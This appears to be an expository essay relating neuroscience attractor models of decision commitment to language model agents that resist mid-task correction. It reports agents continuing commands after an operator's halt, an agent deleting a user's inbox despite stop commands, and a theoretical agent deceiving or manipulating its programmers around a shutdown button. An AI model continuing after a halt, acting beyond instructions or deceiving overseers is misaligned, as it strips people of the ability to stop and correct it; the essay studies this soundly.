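# Attractor models of commitment and language model agents that resist correction mid-task

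## Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

An attractor is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. Neuroscientists use attractors to model decisions. In these models, activity in a group of neurons settles into one of several stable patterns, one for each option, and only a strong enough push moves it to another. Language model agents, which are language models run in a loop so that they can act on a computer, sometimes keep to a plan they have started even after the user corrects it, which looks similar. The attractor model offers one possible explanation. Simpler ones include that the correction never reached the agent, or that the agent could not work out how to change course.

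In a small experiment, Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, a message in the conversation announced a halt at the operator's request, with instructions to "issue no further commands" and report the work so far. The agent kept going in all 20 trials, even though its final message always acknowledged the halt. It ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the checks, and tended to mention the halt only after writing its summary, sometimes with an apology.

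A redirection is a user message during a task that adds to, revises, withdraws or halts the original request. Plan lock-in occurs when an agent keeps pursuing its earlier plan after receiving a redirection it was able to follow. The server experiment comes close to a pure case of plan lock-in, because the agents had plainly read the halt message and stopping takes no skill. However, the message opened with a machine-readable code, so an agent might have doubted that it came from the person in charge. The experiment also used old models on a trivial task, and other models behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the same message arrived in the output of a command.

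Users routinely correct agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to log them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In a further 45.7%, they pushed back against its output by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Most corrections in coding therefore come after a stretch of work has ended. Users changed the goal itself less often, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

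### How an agent runs, and where a correction enters

A language model only writes text. A program called the harness turns that text into action, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes its parts. The harness sends the model a request and reads the reply. If the reply calls a tool, for example to run a shell command or fetch a web page, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the model a new request. One request with its tool runs is a step. A turn lasts from the message that starts the work until the harness returns control, and Joshi's own harness allows about 100 steps per turn.

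At each step, the model has only the context that the harness resends to it. The context contains the user's request, the model's earlier replies, any plan it wrote down and the results of its tool calls. Late in a task, most of the context is the agent's own choices and their results, and a correction is a line or two at the end.

Whether the model sees a correction in time depends on the harness. Joshi found two main designs. In one, the harness queues a message sent during a turn and delivers it when the next turn begins, so an agent that seems to ignore its user may not have received the message yet. In the other, the harness adds the message to the running turn at the next step, and the model reads it before choosing its next action. A stop button acts on the harness and needs no cooperation from the model, but it can still fail. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode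 of the harness, the record immediately showed the command as aborted, but the command kept running and finished its work. This happened in all three trials and did not involve the model.

An agent can also lose the user's constraints during a long task. When the record outgrows what the model can read, the harness replaces older parts with a summary (compaction), and a loosely written summary can omit those constraints. A much-quoted case from February 2026 seems to have begun this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. An agent cannot resist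 an instruction that is no longer in its context, so that part of the episode is not plan lock-in. The agent's failure to obey her repeated commands to stop is harder to classify, because their effect would also depend on how and when the harness delivered them.

The harness may even prompt the agent to continue. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by persistent agents, the software sends the agent messages in the user's role with the instruction to "keep going until you have finished the requested task". The first line of each message marks it as automatic. System prompts for several of the models contain similar instructions. An agent that continues after a correction under such a prompt may be following the prompt instead of the user's correction.

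### Four kinds of redirection

Suppose a user asks an agent to order forty blue chairs for delivery by Friday, then sends one of four messages.

| Redirection | Message | Result if the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "They need armrests too." | An order that meets part of the request |
| Revision | "Sorry, I meant grey." | The wrong chairs |
| Retraction | "Friday no longer matters." | An acceptable order, perhaps at needless cost |
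| Halt | "Stop, don't order anything." | An order the user does not want |

The first three categories come from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which builds a test of web-browsing agents around them. There, a retraction removes a detail of the request and keeps the rest. The halt comes from Munirathinam's specification, which requires an agent to stop the current operation, allows only the minimal step needed to leave things safe, and forbids treating an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

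Success after a retraction is weak evidence that an agent changed its plan, because an agent that is never told of the retraction can still succeed. Zou and colleagues found that many did, whereas agents that were never told of a revision almost always failed. Revisions and halts are better tests of persistence because an agent cannot satisfy both the old plan and the new request.

The right response to a correction also depends on when it arrives. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that take spoken instructions, points out that an agent can often revise an internal plan without any outside effect, while an operation already under way may need cancelling, a compensating action or a person's help. If the agent has already ordered blue chairs when the user changes the colour to grey, it is better to spend a few steps cancelling that order than to just place a second one for grey chairs.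 Counting the actions that follow a correction can therefore misclassify this cleanup as resistance.

### Corrigibility, obedience and skill at replanning

In AI safety, the disposition to accept correction is called corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they set four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. The people entitled to correct an agent during a task include the user and the operator.

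Obedience is only part of what makes an agent correctable in the middle of a task. Soares and colleagues show why with a model of a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent earns the value of its task, v. If they press it and the agent shuts down, it earns a fixed reward, c. If the probability of a press is p, the agent's expected score is (1 − p)v + pc.

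If an agent scores v = 10 for completing its task and c = 2 for shutting down when the button is pressed, and the probability of a press is p = 0.5, its expected score is 6. Suppose the agent can reduce p to 0.1 by deceiving the programmers, which lowers the task value by one point. Its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so an agent that maximises its score will deceive them. This agent still shuts down whenever somebody presses the button, but it is not corrigible, because it deceives the programmers to make a press less likely. If the reward for shutting down is too large, the agent instead tries to get the button pressed. At c = 20, giving up one point of task value to raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts its expected score from 15 to 18.9. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form, and they found no scoring rule that met all their conditions.

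Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An agent that talks its user out of three corrections and then drops its plan at the fourth would not be corrigible by this definition.

An agent that is willing to accept a correction may still lack the skill to replan. It may accept "grey" and still order blue chairs because it reused a saved basket and forgot what was in it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' complaints about agents and counts these failures separately. Violations of explicit instructions make up 13.0% of the reports, and failures to adapt a plan to changed circumstances make up 0.5%. The gap may mean that unwillingness is the more common problem, but users see only the outcome, and a failed attempt to comply can look just like a refusal.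 A request to stop tests willingness better than a request to revise, because stopping usually requires very little replanning. If an agent fails to make a revision, the failure alone doesn't show whether it lacked willingness or skill.

### A basin of designs and a basin of plans

A basin of attraction is the set of states from which a system settles into a given attractor. The phrase is already used in writing on corrigibility for something quite different from an agent's plan.

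Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, observes that an agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences. If its makers gave it a distorted version of their own preferences, the distortion will tend to persist in whatever it builds. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even a rough knowledge of those preferences is enough to tell it that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it will help its makers find and repair its faults. The makers therefore need only get close enough, because a range of imperfect designs will lead towards the same good outcome. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam. He calls the argument a simplification, "not at all formal", and grants that some small changes to a mind would still lead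 it away from that outcome.

Jeremy Gillen thinks the picture is misleading. He argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that a design returns to the basin through ordinary engineering, in which people test the system, notice a problem and fix it. This process fixes only the problems people can detect. He compares it to the work of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find leaks on the lake, but has to use theory to find weaknesses that only a storm would expose. For AI, the storm is the point at which a system has done a great deal of research, improved itself and thought hard about its own goals. In Gillen's view, training makes matters worse, because training against a bad behaviour removes the behaviour without revealing whether its cause is gone.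 Asking the system for help does not solve the problem, since it too can only speculate about conditions it has not met.

In the best reply to that last step, a commenter asked why there could be no middle ground, in which a system already meeting the new conditions notices its motives shifting and says so while it still wants to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought most cases are more abrupt, because people who notice that they no longer endorse a habit generally do so all at once. The response was that people often take a long time to learn to act differently after rejecting a habit, and that loss of religious faith very often comes in stages, with doubts before the break. Gillen accepted this as a decent comparison and agreed that outsiders can sometimes catch the process and redirect it. The exchange weakens his case where change is slow and the system reports it honestly,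 but does little to weaken it for faults that show no sign until conditions change. Neither side has an experiment showing how common each kind of case is.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) notes that the people correcting a system may have distorted values themselves, and a system that faithfully tracks them would inherit the distortion. Christiano's argument would then also need a basin of attraction around sound human values. Such a basin would help other approaches to alignment too, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage over them.

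The attractor account of plan lock-in describes one agent during one task, with the model's weights fixed. The states are the situations the agent can be in as it works, the attractor is continuing with the current plan, and the push comes from the user's message. Christiano's basin, by contrast, concerns successive versions of a system, and he needs it to be broad because designers will miss their exact target. A user who wants to redirect an agent needs the basin of its plan to be shallow, with a barrier between the plan and its alternatives low enough for one plain sentence to move the agent across.

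So a corrigible agent would have a stable disposition to accept correction and plans it can easily abandon. Evidence that an agent has one of these is weak evidence that it has the other. The agents on Munirathinam's server, for example, acknowledged the halt, sometimes with an apology, and finished the job anyway.

An agent can also abandon its plan too easily. It reads web pages, files and messages from other agents, any of which may contain text that looks like an order. Joshi's rule is that a harness should treat all such text as data. A good agent would keep its plan when it reads a stray sentence on a web page but drop it when its user says so, so the depth of its commitment should be judged against a particular kind of push.

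Software can supply part of this without relying on the model's disposition. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a program that discards the rest of the plan when a new user message arrives and starts again from the updated request. It counts a completed requirement as still done only if the new request leaves that requirement unchanged. If the user writes "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday", the agent has no unfinished Tuesday plan to go back to, although its earlier calls for Tuesday stay in its history.

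## How an attractor model makes a decision and holds it

Calling a plan deep or shallow means little without a model that defines depth. Neuroscientists developed such a model for decisions using a much simpler task than an agent's. A monkey watches a patch of moving dots on a screen. Some dots drift together left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction of the drift with an eye movement. The task is harder when the coherence, the percentage of dots that move together, is lower.

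### A circuit that chooses and remembers

Some neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex fire faster and faster while the animal watches the dots, then keep firing during a delay before it responds. Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, simulated a circuit that does both. Of its 2,000 neurons, 1,600 excite other neurons and 400 inhibit them. Two groups of 240 excitatory neurons make the decision. Group A receives more input when the dots move left, and group B receives more when they move right.

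Connections inside each group are 1.7 times as strong as the baseline, so a group that fires excites itself. Both groups also excite the inhibitory neurons, which inhibit both groups. Most of the excitation within the circuit passes through NMDA receptors, channels whose current takes about 100 milliseconds to fade. Every neuron also receives a large amount of random background input.

Before the dots appear, both groups fire at a few spikes per second. The dots drive both groups, and inhibition rises too. If the coherence is low, the two firing rates stay close for several hundred milliseconds. Then one group pulls ahead, partly because of the evidence and partly by chance. Its lead grows because it excites itself more and drives more of the inhibition that suppresses the other group. The circuit settles with one group firing at about 20 spikes per second and the other at about 3. The two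 possible settled states, one for each choice, are the attractors.

When Wang removed the dots after one second, the winning group kept firing through a two-second delay. Its rate during the delay did not depend on the coherence, so the circuit stored the choice but not the strength of the evidence. At zero coherence, when there was no evidence for either side, the circuit still picked each side in about half of 1,000 trials. It did the same when Wang removed every fluctuation from the stimulus, so background noise was enough to produce a choice.

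Self-excitation explains how a circuit whose parts have a time constant of 100 milliseconds can weigh evidence for a second or more. Each group's activity fades, but the group excites itself enough to replace most of what it loses. In a simplified linear version, if this feedback replaces a fraction w of the activity, the effective time constant is 100/(1 − w) milliseconds, which is two seconds at w = 0.95.

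Stronger self-excitation helps only up to a point. When Wang weakened the connections inside each group from 1.7 to 1.4 times the baseline, the circuit accumulated evidence for only 200 to 300 milliseconds, could not separate the options at low coherence and kept no memory of the stimulus once it ended. When he strengthened them to 1.8 times the baseline, the winning group fired twice as fast during the delay, but the circuit decided too early, and its accuracy at 6.4% coherence fell from 72% to 60%.

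Wang also reversed the direction of the dots partway through a trial. At 6.4% coherence, the circuit chose A in 72% of trials without a reversal and in 28% when the reversal came at the start. Later reversals had steadily less effect, and after about 700 milliseconds they had almost none. By then the circuit had usually reached an attractor, and the groups' own activity outweighed the weak input. Commitment is the point after which the favoured option no longer changes without unusual input.

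A stronger reversal could still overturn the choice. When Wang reversed the dots after one second and raised their coherence above 70 to 80%, the circuit always switched to B, although this took several seconds.

### Two equations in place of 2,000 neurons

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced the circuit to two variables, S₁ and S₂. Each is the average fraction of NMDA channels that one group holds open. In the simplest version, the equations for the first group are

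dS₁/dt = −S₁/τ + (1 − S₁)·γ·H(u₁)

u₁ = J·S₁ − K·S₂ + I₀ + I₁ + noise

and those for the second group swap the subscripts. The term −S₁/τ describes channels closing, with τ = 100 milliseconds. The next term describes channels opening. H converts the group's total input current, u₁, into a firing rate, γ is a constant, and the factor (1 − S₁) appears because only closed channels can open. In the second equation, J·S₁ is the group's excitation of itself and K·S₂ is the inhibition it receives because the other group is active. I₀ is the background input and I₁ is the evidence.

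Late evidence has little effect because a group that has reached the decision threshold receives far more current from itself than from the dots. In the published values, the dots supply each group with about 0.016 nanoamperes when there is no net motion. A group firing at 15 spikes per second, the rate at which Wong and Wang count a decision as made, supplies itself with about 0.13 nanoamperes, eight times as much. At 6.4% coherence, the two groups' inputs from the dots differ by only 0.002 nanoamperes.

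The model's two variables, S₁ and S₂, form the axes of a plane. Before the dots appear, the plane has three attractors: an undecided resting state and one state for each choice. The dots remove the resting state and leave the two choice states, whose basins are separated by a line called the basin boundary. A push that carries the state across this boundary changes the outcome. With no net motion, the circuit starts exactly on the boundary and noise tips it to one side. Net motion to the left shifts the boundary so that the circuit starts inside A's basin. At about 70% coherence, the weaker attractor merges with a point on the boundary and vanishes, which explains why Wang's strongest reversals always worked.

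When the dots disappear, the resting state becomes stable again, but the circuit stays where it is because the attractor for its choice still exists. A further input can return the circuit to rest and erase its memory of the choice. Wong and Wang found that in a narrow range of weaker self-excitation, from 1.58 to 1.6 times the baseline, the circuit makes a choice but loses it when the dots disappear.

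### The simplest case

A single variable is enough to show the main quantities. Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, proved that many circuits of this type simplify near the point where competition begins. Every other difference dies away quickly, and only the difference between the two groups, x, changes slowly. In its simplest stable form, the equation for x is

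dx/dt = ax − x³ + I + noise

A positive x favours A and a negative x favours B. The term ax pushes the state away from indecision, −x³ keeps it from growing without limit, and I is the net evidence for A. The number a sets how strongly the system commits.

The equation also describes a ball rolling through thick syrup on a landscape of height

U = −ax²/2 + x⁴/4 − Ix

The ball moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and noise jostles it. With no evidence (I = 0), the landscape is flat where ax − x³ = 0, at x = 0 and x = ±√a. Its curvature is 3x² − a. At x = 0 this equals −a, so that point is a hilltop, where the ball cannot stay. At x = ±√a it equals 2a, so those points are valley floors, the attractors. The hilltop has height 0 and the floors have height −a²/4, so the barrier between the valleys (the basin depth) is a²/4.

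Suppose the ball rests at +√a and a steady input pushes it towards B. As the ball moves, the slope pushes back with a force of ax − x³. This force is greatest where a − 3x² = 0, at x = √(a/3), where it equals 2(a/3)^(3/2). A push weaker than this maximum only shifts the resting point, and the ball rolls back when the push ends. A stronger push removes the valley at +√a, as high coherence did in the circuit.

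Before the choice, the ball sits on the hilltop and the slightest input sends it to B. Reversing a choice therefore takes more input than preventing it would have, an effect called hysteresis.

Noise alone can also carry the ball over the barrier if it has enough time. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for how long this takes. If D is the strength of the noise (the noise term is √(2D) times standard white noise), the ball crosses at an average rate of

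√2·a/(2π) · exp(−a²/(4D))

The factor in front of the exponential comes from the curvatures, which are 2a at the floor and a at the hilltop. The exponential comes from the barrier and usually matters far more. The table compares two systems that differ only in a, with D = 0.1 in both.

| Quantity | Formula | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from attractor to boundary | √a | 1 | 1.41 |
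| Steady opposing input that abolishes the attractor | 2(a/3)^(3/2) | 0.385 | 1.09 |
| Barrier height | a²/4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean time to escape by noise | 2π/(√2·a) · exp(a²/(4D)) | 54 | 49,000 |

Doubling *a* moves the boundary 1.4 times as far away, but the ball takes about 900 times as long to escape. A system could therefore look almost permanently committed when left alone and still give way to a push less than three times as strong as the one needed before.

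The formula becomes exact only as the noise becomes very small relative to the barrier. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) found it a workable approximation in simulations with D at about a fifth of the barrier. Here D is a tenth of the barrier at a = 2 but two fifths at a = 1, so the shallow case needs checking. For a single variable, Berglund also gives an exact integral for the mean time, which is about 66 at a = 1 and 51,000 at a = 2. The formula's estimates are therefore 18% too low at a = 1 and 4% too low at a = 2.

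When the noise is small, the ball's chance of escaping the valley in the next moment also does not depend on how long it has been there. So if a real system becomes harder to redirect the longer it pursues a choice, something must be deepening the valley or moving the state further from the boundary.

### Depth, distance and the push required

In the table, every measure of commitment rises with a, but the measures can also move in opposite directions. Stretching the landscape for a = 1 to twice its width, without changing its height, keeps the barrier at 0.25 but doubles the distance from the attractor to the boundary. The slopes are half as steep, so a steady push of 0.19, rather than 0.385, is enough to remove the attractor. Yet the mean escape time rises from 54 to 217, because the ball has to move further to escape. *Dynamical symmetries in the fluctuation-driven regime* (2025) likewise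 treats the distance between basins and their relative shallowness as separate influences on changes of mind.

The duration of a push matters as well as its strength. The next table shows how long a constant push towards B must last to get the ball past the boundary. The ball starts at the attractor for A, in the original landscape with a = 1 and the noise removed.

| Strength of push | Shortest time needed | Strength × time | Strength² × time |
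|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never enough | – | – |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

A push of 0.3 fails even if it lasts for 100 units of time, for a total (strength times duration) of 30, because the slope of the landscape cancels it before the state reaches the boundary. A push of 10 succeeds with a total of just over 1 because it ends before the slope has much effect. A very brief push needs a total that matches the distance to the boundary, while a very long one needs a strength greater than the steepest slope on the way.

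Depth corresponds to the last column. Berglund's review shows that for a push to cross the barrier, however it varies and however long it lasts, its squared strength added up over time must be at least four times the barrier height. Here that minimum is 1.0, and the push of 0.5 comes closest to it. A single push, whether it succeeds or fails, therefore cannot show how deep a basin is.

With noise, a weak push can dislodge the system from an attractor if it lasts long enough. At a = 2, an opposing input of 0.3 is little more than a quarter of the input needed to abolish the attractor, but it lowers the barrier from 1 to 0.61. At D = 0.1, this cuts the mean escape time from 49,000 to about 1,100. The lower barrier makes a random fluctuation far more likely to carry the system across, but the input has to last until that happens.

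### What the simple landscape leaves out

The landscape with two valleys has no undecided resting state, but Wong and Wang's circuit has one whenever the dots are absent. According to Roxin and Ledberg, circuits that can hold a choice in memory probably differ from the simple equation in the same way. Their strong self-excitation creates the two choice attractors while the undecided state is still stable, so the landscape has three valleys. A push could then move the circuit out of one choice without moving it into the other.

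An attractor model may not have a landscape. Wong and Wang call their one-dimensional drawing of one "purely illustrative", because the state of their model moves in two dimensions. *One dimensional Fokker-Planck reduced dynamics of decision making models in Computational Neuroscience* (2011) adds that the forces in the two-variable model are not the slopes of any single surface, so the escape formula does not apply to it directly. Depth can still have a meaning in such a system, because the general theory that Berglund reviews needs only rules of motion and small random disturbances. In that theory, the least effort needed to reach the boundary replaces the barrier height and sets how fast the escape time grows as the noise shrinks.

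### Commitment by rule: the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, the main alternative in psychology, adds up the evidence for A minus the evidence for B, together with noise, until the total reaches an upper or a lower bound, which settles the choice. The model has no valleys, and accumulation stops at the bound because a rule ends it. The model is simple and fits a great deal of data on accuracy and reaction times.

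Wang objected that the drift-diffusion model leaves out how neurons would subtract one side's evidence from the other's, where the noise comes from and how the choice stays in memory. His circuit accounts for all three. It also uses a threshold, but only to time the response, and the neurons keep reacting to input after they cross it. Wong and Wang add that their model naturally produces errors that are slower than correct answers, as monkeys do, while the basic drift-diffusion model does not. Roxin and Ledberg weaken this argument by noting that the drift-diffusion model can also produce slow errors if the strength of the evidence varies between trials.

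The two models differ most in the effect of evidence that comes after the choice. Once the total has hit a bound, later evidence has no effect, however strong, whereas an attractor can resist weak evidence and still give way to strong evidence. In an agent, a harness that holds the user's message until the turn ends would act like a bound, because even the most forceful wording could not affect that turn.

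The drift-diffusion model also differs from an attractor model before the total reaches a bound, because only the total evidence counts. A push of 0.3 for 100 units of time therefore has exactly the same effect as a push of 30 for one unit. In the double well with a = 1, only the second push succeeds.

In *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* (2021), Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues compared the models by simulating decisions about a fluctuating stimulus. In the model where accumulation stops at a bound, larger fluctuations gave early evidence even more weight, because the total reached a bound sooner. In the double-well model, early evidence also dominated while the fluctuations were small. As they grew, the state began to jump between valleys, and late evidence came to dominate. Longer stimuli had the same effect because they left more time for a jump.

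Between these extremes, larger fluctuations made the double well more accurate. Evidence for A makes B's valley shallower than A's, and the time to escape a valley grows exponentially with its depth. At a = 2 and D = 0.1, a constant input of only 0.1 towards A makes the state leave B's valley about sixteen times as readily as A's. Moderate noise therefore corrects many early mistakes and undoes few correct choices. Albantakis and Deco (*Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, 2011) and Atiya, Rañó and colleagues (*A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind*, 2019) extended attractor circuits to reproduce the changes of mind people make after they have begun to act.

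## Evidence for commitment in the brain

Simulations show that a circuit could commit to a choice by settling into an attractor, but not that brains work this way. The most direct test is to push an animal's brain activity away from a choice and see whether the activity returns.

### Disturbing a choice in mice

Mice can learn to wait through a delay after a cue before licking left or right in response to it. During the delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal region that plans the movement, keep firing at rates that predict which way the mouse will lick. Several mechanisms could sustain this firing. The cells themselves might be slow, so their activity outlasts the cue. The network might be a continuous attractor, which can hold any level of activity, or it might have two discrete attractors, like the valleys of the double well.

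Inagaki and colleagues (2019) recorded from inside single ALM neurons and injected current into them. According to the Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019), the cells' internal dynamics did not slow down during the delay, so the explanation had to lie in the network. The team then used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to disturb ALM briefly during the delay. Its activity quickly recovered from most disturbances. Occasionally it switched to the state for the other lick, and the mouse then licked the wrong way. Both results fit the valleys, since a ball on flat ground would stay wherever the push left it.

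In the recordings, activity in ALM ramps up during the delay instead of staying level, which does not fit two fixed valleys. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review, lists three explanations: the state shifts along a continuous attractor, it decays slowly towards a discrete one, or an outside input moves a discrete attractor and the state follows. The review favours an outside input, because activity recovered too quickly and switched too sharply for the other two explanations.

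Whether the brain uses discrete attractors may also depend on the task. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice had to learn when to lick as the delay changed during a session. ALM and the striatum, a deeper region connected to it, together produced ramping activity that worked as an adjustable timer. A timer needs to hold many intermediate values, which two discrete attractors cannot do. Other lasting brain states may not involve discrete attractors at all. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the mouse hypothalamus whose activity during aggression approximates a line attractor, a continuous attractor with one dimension.

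If an outside input keeps moving the valleys, a choice could become harder to dislodge as the delay goes on. Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in mice. They used light to stimulate the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, as a cue. The mice licked one way if they detected the stimulation and the other way if there was none. On some trials, the researchers stimulated the same area again during the delay as a distraction. Earlier distractions were more likely to change which way the mice licked, according to Janelia (2021), the research campus where the team worked.

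Late distractions still reached the motor cortex at full strength, but the activity that encoded the choice had become less sensitive to them. A strong, consistent pattern of firing was also harder to disrupt than a weak one.

To explain the change, the team trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the recordings. In the network, the attractors for the two choices moved further apart during the delay. Janelia describes the result as a barrier that grows over time, which a strong enough signal can still cross. These descriptions are not equivalent, because distance and barrier height can change separately. A brief push such as a distraction mainly tests the distance, so the mice's behaviour does not show that their basins became deeper.

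### Reading a monkey's decision as it forms

In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) timed their pushes according to the state of the decision, because a push at a fixed time catches some decisions when they are nearly final and others when they have barely begun. Two monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction by reaching for a target. Electrodes recorded from their premotor and motor cortex, and every 10 milliseconds a computer converted the latest activity into one number, the decision variable. Its sign indicates which choice the monkey favours, and its size gives the confidence of that prediction in log odds. A value of 3 means odds of e³ (about 20) to 1, or a 95% probability.

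To check these predictions, the team stopped the dots when the decision variable reached a chosen value, so the monkey had to respond at once. Over 5,876 trials, the monkeys' choices matched the predicted probabilities to within 2 percentage points on average.

The team then measured the effect of extra evidence. When the decision variable reached a chosen size between 1 and 4, the computer added a 200-millisecond pulse of slightly stronger motion to the left or right. The team kept the pulse small so that the animals would not notice it and change their strategy. It changed the coherence by 2 percentage points for one monkey and 4.5 for the other. In almost 40,000 trials, the pulses shifted both the decision variable and the final choices slightly in the direction of the added motion. They had less effect when the decision variable was already large.

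The pulses also had less effect later in the trial. Large values of the decision variable tend to occur late, so the team compared pulses at similar times but different values, and vice versa. Time and the size of the decision variable had separate effects.

Peixoto and colleagues conclude that two common kinds of model cannot explain the effect of time: drift-diffusion with fixed bounds, and competition between two groups of neurons without a stopping rule (they cite Wang's circuit as an example). In both, the effect of a pulse should depend only on its strength and the model's current state. The results fit a bound that moves closer over time, or an urgency signal, an input that grows with time and pushes the animal to decide.

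The argument against Wang's circuit is inconclusive because the decision variable is only part of the circuit's state. Even the reduced version has two variables, and their sum can change while their difference stays the same. Premotor activity does carry information that the decision variable leaves out. In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, activity before the stimulus predicted how quickly a monkey would respond but not which option it would choose. The pulses are stronger evidence against a simpler model, in which the decision variable moves through a fixed landscape.

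*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence for an urgency signal. It reports neural activity recorded from several motor, prefrontal and deeper regions in monkeys. Some of the strongest patterns tracked a rising urgency to decide, and another tracked a transition from deliberation to commitment. A growing input of this kind could change the landscape of an attractor circuit and so explain why late pulses had less effect.

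The pulses were too weak to show whether commitment was absolute, as at a bound, or still reversible, as in an attractor. Distinguishing the two would require a strong pulse after the monkey had committed.

### The moment of commitment in rats

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to find the moment of commitment. They trained 12 rats to listen to clicks from the left and right and then turn to the side with more clicks. The clicks played for 0.2 to 1 second. Each rat had to keep its nose in a port until they ended, so its movements did not reveal when it had decided. Probes in the frontal cortex and striatum recorded about 320 neurons at a time.

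The analysis separated the effect of each click on neural activity from the neurons' own dynamics, which move the activity between clicks. An artificial neural network learned both influences from the recordings without assuming any particular attractor model, and two dimensions were enough to describe them. Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in activity. Later, the neurons' own dynamics drove most of it, and the activity turned nearly at right angles to the direction in which the clicks pushed it.

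The team proposed that this turn marks commitment. To time it in individual trials, they used a modified drift-diffusion model in which each neuron's relation to the decision changes when the accumulated evidence reaches a bound. With this model, they detected a moment of commitment in 34.7% of trials. Its timing varied widely, and it could come a second or more before the rat moved.

If the rat has made up its mind by then, later clicks should not affect its choice. The team tested this in 9,397 trials in which that moment fell at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks. Clicks influenced the choice before that moment, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero afterward. When the team aligned the same kind of data to the start of the clicks instead, the abrupt drop became a smooth curve, because rats commit at different times.

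This is strong evidence that rats commit before they act. However, the team's model detected no moment of commitment in about two thirds of trials. The rats were less accurate in those trials, as the team expected if some trials ended before the rat had committed. But the model had also predicted that more trials would contain a detectable moment. Since all the clicks were ordinary, the experiment does not show whether a much stronger signal could have changed a rat's mind.

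The rats also never reported when they had decided. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* describes a task in which a monkey ends the stimulus by looking at a neutral target once it has decided, and then looks at a second target to report its choice.

The rat recordings contradict some attractor models. In the standard theories, activity moves along a line as evidence accumulates, and is drawn back to the line if it strays. When Luo and colleagues limited their method to these dynamics, it fitted the recordings less well. The average path still resembles the double well, because the starting point is unstable and the network's own push grows with distance from it. In *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making*, Piet, Erlich and colleagues had earlier used a two-attractor model to explain the effects of silencing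 one of the same regions. Evidently, a model can account for an animal's choices and still be wrong about how its neural activity changes.

### A landscape inferred from neurons

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, found a simpler picture in monkeys. Two monkeys judged whether a still checkerboard had more red or more green squares, then touched a target when ready. The team assumed that a single variable, x, governs the decision and moves like the ball in syrup, but let the recordings determine the shape of the landscape. Their equation is

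dx/dt = −D·Φ′(x) + √(2D) × white noise

where Φ′ is the slope of the landscape Φ. This is the earlier ball equation with height measured in units of the noise, Φ = U/D.

The team fitted the model to each neuron separately, and the landscapes were very similar across the 184 neurons for which the fit succeeded. In each, the activity started near the top of a slope down to the correct choice, with a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. When the checkerboard was easier, the slope was steeper and the barrier higher, which is similar to how evidence tilts the double well.

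This barrier lies between the undecided state and the wrong choice, so it measures how hard the wrong choice was to reach. It doesn't measure the basin depth of a finished choice, which is how hard that choice would be to leave, because the model ends each trial as soon as x reaches the boundary for either choice.

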